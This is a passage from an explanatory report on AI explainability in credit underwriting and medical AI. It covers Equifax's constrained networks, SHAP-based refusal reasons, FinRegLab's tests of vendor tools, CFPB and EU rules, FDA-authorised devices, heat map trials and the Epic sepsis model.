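Gunning had wanted the computational model, due 24 months into the programme, to predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. The psychology team was to check its predictions against the other teams' results. In their retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues conceded that this "proved to be a bridge too far". Without such a model, designers still had to find out by experiment whether an explanation would help. Gunning and his colleagues also concluded that there was "no universal solution", because a doctor, a patient and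 a review board need different explanations of the same diagnosis. They thought a system that could adjust its explanations to each audience was still well beyond the state of the art.

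## Credit decisions by machine learning, 2016 to 2026

American lenders had less freedom than DARPA's teams to choose what to explain and to whom, because anyone they turned down had a legal right to specific, accurate reasons. Some lenders nevertheless moved from scorecards to machine learning models with hundreds of inputs. By 2023 such models were determining the outcome of hundreds of thousands of applications a week, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) by FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre that tests financial technology.

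Lenders could get reasons for a model's credit decisions either by restricting the model so that each factor moved the score in only one direction, or by leaving it unrestricted and calculating the reasons afterwards, usually with SHAP. Companies sold both approaches as solutions to the black box problem.

### What Equifax, Upstart and the CFPB said

Equifax, a company that compiles Americans' borrowing records, made the boldest claim in March 2018, when it launched NeuroDecision, a neural network for credit scoring. In its press release (Equifax, 2018), the company acknowledged that the "fundamental challenge" with neural networks had been explaining the basis for an outcome, as the law requires, but claimed that its own models were both more accurate and explainable. It also called NeuroDecision the first "regulatory-compliant" machine learning system for this purpose. It mentioned a review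 by regulators and experts but didn't name them or give any accuracy figures. Customers were already using the product, so the claim was about an existing system rather than future research.

Upstart, which scores loan applicants for banks, dealt with the CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency, mainly over discrimination. In September 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart its first "no-action letter", which typically assures a company that the agency will not act against it on specified matters. The agency issued a second, three-year letter in November 2020. That letter covered discrimination claims under the credit law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

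In return, Upstart had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to its model. Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans in 2021, worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB. In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB it wanted to add a large number of variables, and the CFPB needed time to review them. Upstart asked to end the letter early, and the CFPB agreed that June. Upstart said it had to keep its models "accurate and up-to-date" while the economy was changing. That may well be true, but it also means Upstart gave up legal protection to change its model without waiting for the regulator.

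In *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post that Orrick's *CFPB seeking innovation in adverse action notices when using artificial intelligence* (2020) dates to 7 July 2020, the CFPB wrote that industry was developing tools to "accurately explain complex AI decisions" and added that "we expect more methods will emerge". It reassured lenders that the rules were flexible, since they could give reasons that were not on the sample forms and did not have to explain how a factor had counted against someone.

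The CFPB also listed three questions it wanted to explore. The first was how to identify the principal reasons for a decision, because the CFPB's example methods were decades old. The second was how accurate explanation methods were for deep learning and other complex models. The third was how to describe the reasons accurately and understandably. The CFPB was still asking these basic questions about whether a refusal notice is true nearly three years after its first letter to Upstart.

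### Forcing each factor to push the score one way

In an unrestricted network, the same change can help one applicant and hurt another. *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020) describes how Equifax prevents this by removing "negative paths".

In a network with one layer of intermediate units, each path runs from an input through one unit to the score. Multiplying the two weights along a path shows whether increasing the input raises or lowers the score by that route. Suppose the input is the number of months since an applicant's last late payment, and it reaches the score by two paths. The first has weights of 2 and 0.5, so it adds 1 point a month. The second has weights of 3 and −0.5, so it subtracts 1.5 points a month, but its unit switches on only after 24 months. The score would rise by 1 point a month for two years and then fall by half a point for each further month without a late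 payment.

The general formula is

slope of the score = the sum over units of (weight in × weight out × slope of the unit)

In most neural networks, the slope of a unit's activation function is never negative. The score therefore cannot fall as an input rises if the product of the weights along every path from that input to the score is zero or positive. For a factor that should count against applicants, such as the share of card limits in use, the modeller reverses the signs. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) points out that developers can impose similar restrictions on boosted trees.

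Bilodeau and colleagues had proved that one cannot in general tell from a SHAP value whether a higher income would raise or lower a score. A one-way restriction makes the direction the same for every applicant, so nobody has to infer it from an explanation. The restriction also rules out reversals like the one for length of residence on Taylor's scorecard.

This constraint prevents the model from learning a pattern in which a factor's effect really does change direction. Removing every negative path is also stricter than necessary, because a stronger positive path may outweigh a negative one in every case. The size of each factor's effect can still vary, so another late payment might lower one applicant's score by 10 points and another's by 60, depending on the rest of their records. People cannot follow the network's calculation as they can a points table's, so Equifax overstated the case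 when its 2024 slides called such a model "fully explainable and interpretable".

### How the comparison applicant changes the reasons

Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) argues for the other approach. Zest AI sells lenders software that calculates refusal reasons from Shapley values, and it argues that these methods do not rely on approximations of the model. It describes certain interpretable models as less accurate and "still hard to understand without the help of computers". Equifax has said that rivals often rely on "proxy or on-average explanations", which could harm individual consumers. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims. With either approach, as with a scorecard, the main reasons given for a refusal depend on which comparison the lender chooses.

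An invented model shows how this works with Shapley values. It uses only card use (U, the percentage of card limits in use) and the number of late payments (L):

score = 700 − U − 20L − 0.5 × U × L

The last term makes late payments lower the score more for people who use more of their credit. Both factors can only lower the score, so the model satisfies a one-way restriction. The pass mark is 640. An applicant with 80% card use and two late payments scores 700 − 80 − 40 − 80 = 500, so the lender refuses the loan.

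The applicant scores 200 points less than someone with no card debt and no late payments, who scores 700. Starting from that person's score, changing card use to match the applicant's lowers it by 80 points, and then changing late payments lowers it by another 120. In the opposite order, late payments lower the score by 40 points and card use by 160. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values, which are 120 points for card use and 80 for late payments. The table also compares the applicant with someone who only just passed.

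| Comparison applicant | Comparison score | Points lost through card use | Points lost through late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% card use, no late payments | 700 | 120 | 80 |
| 60% card use, no late payments | 640 | 30 | 110 |

The main reason is card use in the first comparison and late payments in the second, which measures only the difference between 60% and 80% card use.

The difference affects what the applicant might do next. With a perfect payment record and 80% card use, the applicant would score only 620, below the 640 needed for approval. With two late payments and 10% card use, the score would be 640. The second notice would list late payments first, even though avoiding them would not have reversed the decision on its own. Yet its comparison with a successful applicant seems the more natural one.

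*Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (McBurnett, 2019) describes the industry's reason codes as the top four reasons an applicant "did not receive the best possible score", which is closer to the first comparison. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) applied this method, SHAP and integrated gradients to NeuroDecision and an unconstrained network, and concluded that different methods "yield different results". So even a lender that uses a constrained model must choose a comparison, and its customers will rarely know which one it chose.

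### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, Google and several universities ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, using home-equity loan data. They asked teams to build an opaque model that predicted repayment and then explain it. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University decided that the data did not need an opaque model. Its entry sorted related variables into groups, calculated a score for each group and combined those scores into a prediction. An interactive display let people follow the calculation.

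*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), by Cynthia Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin, describes the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which used credit data from FICO. Rudin and Radin reported that deep networks and simpler statistical models differed in accuracy by less than 1%, within the margin of error. A team from Duke entered a transparent model, but the organisers did not let the judges use its display, and another team won. FICO carried out its own evaluation and gave the Duke team a separate award.

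The contest was a better test of accuracy than of explanation, because judges who cannot try a model on new cases can tell whether an explanation is clear but not whether it matches how the model works. Rudin's claim about accuracy concerned her own team's entry, but Bücker and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. Both results come from the same dataset, which has only a couple of dozen variables, so they are weak evidence about models with hundreds.

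FICO kept using neural networks. In *Deep Dive*, Zoldi describes a FICO network that lists and defines the combinations of inputs it has learned, which lenders can then add to a traditional scorecard. Used this way, the network helps people build a readable model, much as TREPAN's trees could replace the networks they came from.

### Testing the vendors' tools

FinRegLab and Stanford researchers ran a much broader test, described in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). They tested tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, and free tools such as SHAP and LIME, using a representative sample of American consumers' credit records from 2009 to 2017. They built four models for the tools to explain: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a set of boosted trees and a large neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four of the companies also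 supplied their own models.

The researchers had no list of true reasons for the large models' decisions, so they tested the explanations by changing the inputs. If a tool named card use as a main reason for a refusal, they altered the applicant's card use and recorded how far the predicted risk moved. For comparison, they also altered randomly chosen factors and factors closely correlated with the ones the tool had named. If the tool had found the important factors, changing those should move the predicted risk the most. This comes much closer to testing faithfulness than asking experts whether the reasons look sensible, as FICO had done with its reasons for fraud alerts.

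Some explanation tools passed FinRegLab's test and others did not. Changing the factors that the best tools named affected the model's prediction more than changing other factors did. With the worst tools, the effect was sometimes smaller than for other factors, and the prediction sometimes moved in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex models, where lenders most need them. Many of the tools that used SHAP did well but some did not, and FinRegLab suggests that differences in implementation and in the cases sampled could explain this. A vendor's statement that it uses SHAP is therefore little assurance by itself that its explanations are reliable.

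The better tools also tended to list more of the same factors, although their results still differed on complex models. Much of the difference came from near-duplicates, where one tool might list payments 30 days late and another might list payments 60 days late. When the researchers combined these into a single "delinquency" category, the tools' results matched much more often. Lenders already group factors like this on their notices, which makes the reasons more consistent but less specific.

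None of the tools could directly identify interactions inside a complex model. FinRegLab gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a balance of $200,000 than on one of $50,000. A notice that cites only late payments omits the effect of the balance. But a more complete notice could be less helpful, because a borrower who is told about the balance might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

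The study also weakens the argument that simple models are always as accurate as complex ones. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) reported in the project's workshop paper that the more complex models generally beat the simpler ones on both accuracy and fairness. However, the credit bureau had hidden the names of some variables, which made it harder for modellers to use their knowledge of lending. Rudin's interpretable models often owed their accuracy to modellers' knowledge of the subject, so the comparison may have favoured the complex models.

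In one study, explanations were a poor guide to making credit models fairer. Two companies recommended dropping the factors most closely related to racial or other disparities. Doing so did little for fairness and made the models significantly less accurate. Congress had added the right to be given reasons partly to discourage discrimination, but the most effective remedy in the study, an automated search through many alternative models, did not require anyone to explain the original model first.

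The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard charity. The researchers did not set out to rank products, so a lender can use the results as a guide for its own tests but not to certify a particular tool. Because the study used research models, it could not show whether real notices were accurate.

### Federal guidance that came and went

In May 2022 the CFPB took a firmer line than in its 2020 blog post. It announced a circular warning that even a model's developers might not know the reasoning behind its outputs, and that lawful notices might then be impossible. A lender could not use technology that prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Mondaq's *CFPB says creditors must provide reasons for taking adverse action* explains that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no excuse. The agency added a banner to the 2020 post calling the post's description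 of the law "incomplete".

The circular stressed that lenders should validate their explanation tools, but according to FinRegLab it did not discuss particular techniques, how to test them or how accurate they had to be. A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with how lenders worded their reasons for denying credit. Lenders often copied these reasons from the checklist on the government's sample form, and in many circumstances this was not enough, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

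The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, counted 67 withdrawals that day. NCLC (2025) notes that the CFPB objected to issuing guidance in general and did not criticise the content of particular documents. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary did not change, so a court could reach the same conclusion about black boxes without the circulars. But the CFPB also said that it was reducing its enforcement work.

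Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The most important one for machine learning removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group. The test had given lenders a reason to run the searches for fairer models that worked best in the FinRegLab study. NCLC's *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections* criticises the new rule.

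In November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets criticised the AI framework of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator that supervises national banks. The group said the framework ignored the fair-lending risks that arise when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

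### Massachusetts and Colorado

States have taken on some of the enforcement. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The attorney general's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how Earnest allegedly produced its reasons for refusing loans. Earnest denies the allegations.

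When employees rejected an applicant manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used facts about the applicant's education, such as the school's rank and its former students' default rate, but some versions of the menu did not include all of these. If the real reason was missing, the employee allegedly picked another. Earnest also used a separate model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee, who had to work out why the lending model had rejected it "without insight" into the decision.

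Only the second of these failures involved a model that staff could not follow. The refinancing model had started out as a scorecard whose variables and weights were chosen by people. A drop-down menu with missing entries would produce false reasons even if the model were a five-row points table. An interpretable model lets a lender give true reasons, but the lender must still put them in the letter.

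From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to tell customers when AI affects decisions about them, show them all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). With all the data, an applicant could spot a debt that belongs to someone else, which a short list of reasons might never reveal. But a list of several hundred inputs would not show which of them led to the refusal.

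### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It was unclear whether this applied when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. In one case, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, scored her, and SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted her data. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have withheld the logic on the grounds that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could have said it did not know the logic.

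A second case established what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how (quoted in SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead show how much different personal data would have changed the result.

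The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, and the Court's suggestion is more useful to applicants than a list of contributions. In the invented credit model, it could reveal that 10% card use would have been enough. The Court also goes further than American law by requiring the company to explain how it used the data, but it did not set a test for accuracy either. SmarterArticles reports that a Polish legal scholar has called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and that three German researchers found that the most popular methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. SHAP, for example, can describe exactly how a model reached a score even if the model is wrong about the applicant.

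### Faithful reasons or compliant ones

The duty to give reasons influenced what companies built. Equifax designed its network around that duty, and a market grew up in tools for producing reasons. Some of those tools can identify factors that drive a model's output. But a lender can meet the formal requirements by sending four plausible phrases, and regulators have never specified how closely those phrases must match the model. The evidence suggests that faithful reasons became possible for many credit models, but it does not establish that applicants usually received them. The allegations against Earnest illustrate how applicants might not receive faithful reasons even when they are possible, although one disputed case cannot show how often this happens.

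Equifax's 2018 claim that its network was explainable gets the grade "kept in a narrower form". Each factor can move the score in only one direction, which makes the direction of each reason dependable, but people still can't see how the network combines the factors. Someone who takes "explainable" to mean only "able to supply the reasons the law requires" could reasonably grade the claim as kept.

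In 2020 the CFPB expected more methods to emerge for explaining complex decisions accurately, and that prediction gets the same grade. More tools appeared, and some passed FinRegLab's tests, but others failed and none could directly identify interactions. The CFPB gave no date and was predicting other people's work, so its prediction is a borderline case for grading. The agency had only expressed an interest in its three open questions, and it has not settled them in the circulars or the main changes to Regulation B.

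Investigators could check real refusal notices with existing scientific methods. Under its settlement, Earnest must keep the inputs and predictions for each application and the parameters of every model it uses. With those records, an investigator could change the factor named in a notice, rerun the model and see whether the score changed.

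## Medical AI, 2016 to 2026

US lenders had to give or offer reasons for every refusal, but for some medical software, Congress let companies avoid regulation by explaining their products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) dates to 13 December 2016, software that advises doctors can fall outside this regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that doctors can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and another is that it does not analyse medical images. Explaining a network that reads X-rays would therefore not exempt it from review, and the company selling it had to satisfy the FDA that it was safe and effective.

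Some developers of image-reading networks left the explanation to later research. In 2017, a Google team that predicted heart risk from photographs of the eye wrote that its results suggested "avenues of future research into the source of these associations". The same year, Joel Dudley of the Deep Patient project was content with a black box that clinical trials had shown to be safe. Neither statement committed anyone to explain a system by a particular date.

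### How many devices the FDA authorised

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised for sale. The earliest device on the list dates from 1995, and the FDA authorised only ten in the first ten years, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, which is also the source for the 2024 figure below. The other annual figures come from *FDA's AI Medical Device List*, a report by the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

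| Year | AI devices authorised |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2023 | 221 |
| 2024 | 253 |
| 2025 | 295 |

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices reached 1,451 entries at the end of 2025, and more than half of them dated from the previous three years. By 4 September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs. About three quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. When the list had 1,247 entries, the FDA had cleared 96% of them through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

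The list gives each device's name, maker, medical field and date of authorisation, but not whether the device explains its outputs. Of the 1,016 devices on the list in December 2024, 15.6% had public summaries with no details about the AI, and another 28.6% had summaries that used only basic AI terms. An audit of 691 devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, found incomplete reporting of study designs, sample sizes, randomised trials and effects on patients.

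The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries omit. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying that listed devices had passed "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness". But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device cannot examine unpublished evidence.

### Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

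In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained neural networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. On new patients, the networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no way to do this. They also estimated age to within 3.3 years on average. Their AUC for predicting heart attacks and similar events over five years was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator, but the test group had only 150 such events.

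To find out what the networks were using, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps and asked ophthalmologists to describe 100 of the images for each prediction, without telling them what the prediction was. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps for body mass index highlighted either nothing in particular or the circular edge of the photograph.

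Poplin and colleagues made these maps with smaller, less powerful networks trained only for that purpose, so the maps could not be a faithful account of the networks that had scored 0.97. The larger networks may have used the same region, but nobody had shown that they did. The maps also did not show whether the useful clue was the disc's size, its colour or the vessels crossing it.

Later researchers used explanations to find ideas to test. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes training a network to recognise sex from 4,746 retinal images and using explanation tools to suggest how men's and women's eyes might differ. The researchers then measured the candidate features in 100 new images, kept the most promising ones, and checked those in 400 more, because testing enough features will turn up some differences by chance. Several differences held up.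 *Futuristic Variations and Analysis in Fundus Images Corresponding to Biological Traits* (2023) lists features that researchers have linked to sex, including the angles between blood vessels and the path of the retinal arteries.

So people did learn something new about how men's and women's retinas differ. But the network may not rely on those differences, and the few that were measured may not be enough to reach 0.97. Researchers could test this by altering one feature in a photograph and checking whether the network's answer changes. Poplin and colleagues' remark about future research is a borderline case, because they gave no date and did not say who would do the work. If it counts as a promise, its grade is "kept in a narrower form".

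### Recognising race from X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot normally do. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, then tried to work out how the networks did it by testing whether simpler information would predict race equally well. (The 2022 journal version is usually cited as Gichoya et al.) The scores below are AUCs for identifying Black patients.

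| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the dataset used in training | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different dataset | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density features removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Body mass index only | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density and age only | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57 to 0.61 |

Body size, breast density and disease predicted race only slightly better than chance, and the networks performed almost as well without information about bone density. They could still recognise race in cropped and degraded images, so the information they used was not confined to one part of the body or to fine detail. Banerjee and colleagues had ruled out several plausible explanations without finding the right one.

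Researchers also took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's existing computations. The new layer scored 0.86, so the disease detector had learned information that could be used to predict race. This does not show that it used that information when making diagnoses.

Banerjee and colleagues worried that if a network misdiagnosed Black patients because it used race, radiologists could not tell from the same images. A hospital could find out by comparing the network's error rates for Black and white patients. This requires a record of each patient's race but no explanation of the network. But according to Banerjee and colleagues, the public FDA documents for authorised products did not report results for the relevant groups of patients.

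### Whether heat maps help doctors

Some clinics were already using heat maps to check software that reads chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*. In 2022 Saporta and colleagues tested how well seven heat map methods located disease, comparing them with radiologists on ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. One measure was overlap, the area that two people or programs both mark divided by the area that at least one of them marks. If a radiologist and a heat map each mark 100 squares and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

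The heat maps' overlap was on average 24% worse than a second human reader's, and up to 76.2% worse for individual conditions. The maps did worst on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, where a doctor might most want help. They did better when the network's confidence was higher.

This tests whether the maps point to the disease, not whether they are faithful. If a network recognises collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly. A low score therefore means that either the map or the network is wrong, but the test cannot show which. In either case, a doctor should not use a low-scoring map to find the edges of a tumour.

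Studies of doctors' decisions have found little extra benefit from heat maps when the AI's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review published in May 2026, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8-point increase with the heat map was small enough to be due to chance.

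A more favourable result appeared in February 2026. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% with heat maps and read about 25% faster. But they read the same 912 images twice, first without the maps and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the images.

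Explanations would be most valuable if they helped doctors notice when the AI was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

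| AI advice | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased models. Some made the fault fairly obvious, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, for example by highlighting low bone density, a sign of old age, when the question was about the lungs. The heat maps' apparent benefit of about two points could easily be chance. The trial did not rule out a benefit of up to 7.2 points, but even that would not have made up for the harm from the biased models.

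DARPA's programme had found explanations more useful when the AI was wrong. Its participants sometimes had time to study a system and look for flaws, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's study each saw a few cases in an online survey. Doctors who used one system every day might learn to recognise its mistakes, but they might also stop looking at the maps.

Language models can give reasons in sentences, which might be clearer than a coloured patch on an X-ray. The trials of heat maps cannot show whether doctors would make better use of such reasons. Persuasive explanations from a language model did not help participants in the 2026 experiment on human decision-making, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600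 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software used by more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

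The model was a logistic regression, the method behind most credit scorecards, so anyone with the list of inputs and weights could have seen what raised a patient's score. But the model was proprietary and, like COMPAS, was opaque largely because it was secret.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Out of every 1,000 patients, about 67 developed sepsis and 180 triggered an alert, but only about 22 did both, according to Patient Safety Solutions. So the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and seven out of eight alerts were false.

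Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients clinicians might otherwise have missed (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That is a real benefit, though there were roughly 37 patients with alerts for each of the 183. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts but not the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

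The gap between the two AUCs came largely from how Epic defined its target. It identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis, which would not help that doctor.

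In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital. They scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
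| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model did slightly worse than guessing in the last row, where a warning would have been most useful. Fewer test results are available for earlier predictions, so the clinicians' actions may not explain the whole decline.

An explanation could have raised suspicion sooner. A doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" among the inputs in 2018 might well have asked whether the model was just following doctors' decisions, much as the pneumonia researchers had noticed the asthma rule. But the list of inputs could not have shown how serious the problem was. The billing codes were not in the weights, so finding that fault required knowing how Epic had built its training data.

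External validation measured how far the model fell short, and hospitals could have done it before switching on the alerts. The result would still have depended on which predictions they included. A hospital that included every prediction up to discharge would have found an AUC of 0.87 and concluded that the model was excellent. Kamran and colleagues chose a better test because they understood that information about treatment could leak into the predictions. The most reliable safeguard would have been a local test using only predictions made before treatment, and a readable list of the model's inputs would have helped people see why such a test was needed.

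Some of the evidence was favorable. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients whose doctors received the model's alerts got antibiotics faster and spent fewer days in hospital. An alert that isn't very accurate can still be useful if it makes busy staff look at a patient again. Results also varied widely by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests.

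Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommended training it on each hospital's own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version there. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis, its AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. False alarms remained common. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

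Epic improved the model by changing the data and the target, but the new version combines many decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the original. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

In its 2021 reply, Epic also said customers had "complete transparency" into the model. The grade is "kept in a narrower form". Michigan's researchers knew what kind of model it was and how Epic had defined sepsis, but still objected that a proprietary model was opaque. The claim described an existing product, and someone who takes "transparency" to mean only access to documentation could give it a higher grade.

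### The "false hope" argument

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current methods for explaining individual AI decisions offered doctors a "false hope". A heat map can show which part of a lung image affected a network's output, but not which feature in that part made the difference. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have noticed themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues accepted that explanations could help developers find faults, but they wanted doctors and regulators to rely on thorough validation instead. They also noted that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work.

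*To explain or not to explain?* sets out related objections. Clinicians may care more about whether advice is reliable than how a system reached it, and some experiments suggest that explanations make wrong predictions harder to spot. Doctors may also mistake a correlation for a cause, as applicants might with the factors in a credit score.

Defenders of explanation reply that medicine needs more than accuracy. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that doctors need to know which factors were crucial to a conclusion so that they can judge it, discuss it with the patient and answer for it if it is wrong. It concedes that existing methods are "somewhat unsatisfactory". *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* adds that performance figures alone cannot ensure that a system is fair.

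These are good reasons to want faithful explanations, but they are not evidence that the available ones are faithful. A doctor who has to justify a decision in court is worse off with a convincing but false account of it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, from April 2026, still describes explanation methods as unstable, inconsistent with one another and insufficiently tested in clinics.

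A harder problem for the argument is that a dangerous model can pass validation. The asthma rule would probably have passed an external test at any hospital that treated asthmatic patients in the same way. People could have discovered the danger only by reading the rule or by running a trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice, and the trial might have revealed it through patients' deaths.

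The trials since 2021 support Ghassemi and her colleagues on heat maps for individual patients. The asthma and antibiotics cases still show why someone should examine a model before it guides treatment. Readable models often make that examination practical for patient records, but not for X-rays or retinal photographs, where hospitals depend much more on testing.

### What the FDA asks for in 2026

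The FDA revised its guidance on software that advises doctors on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the later text. It recommends four kinds of information for software whose basis a doctor is supposed to be able to review:

- what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients;
- which facts about the patient it needs, and why they are relevant;
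- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant details about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

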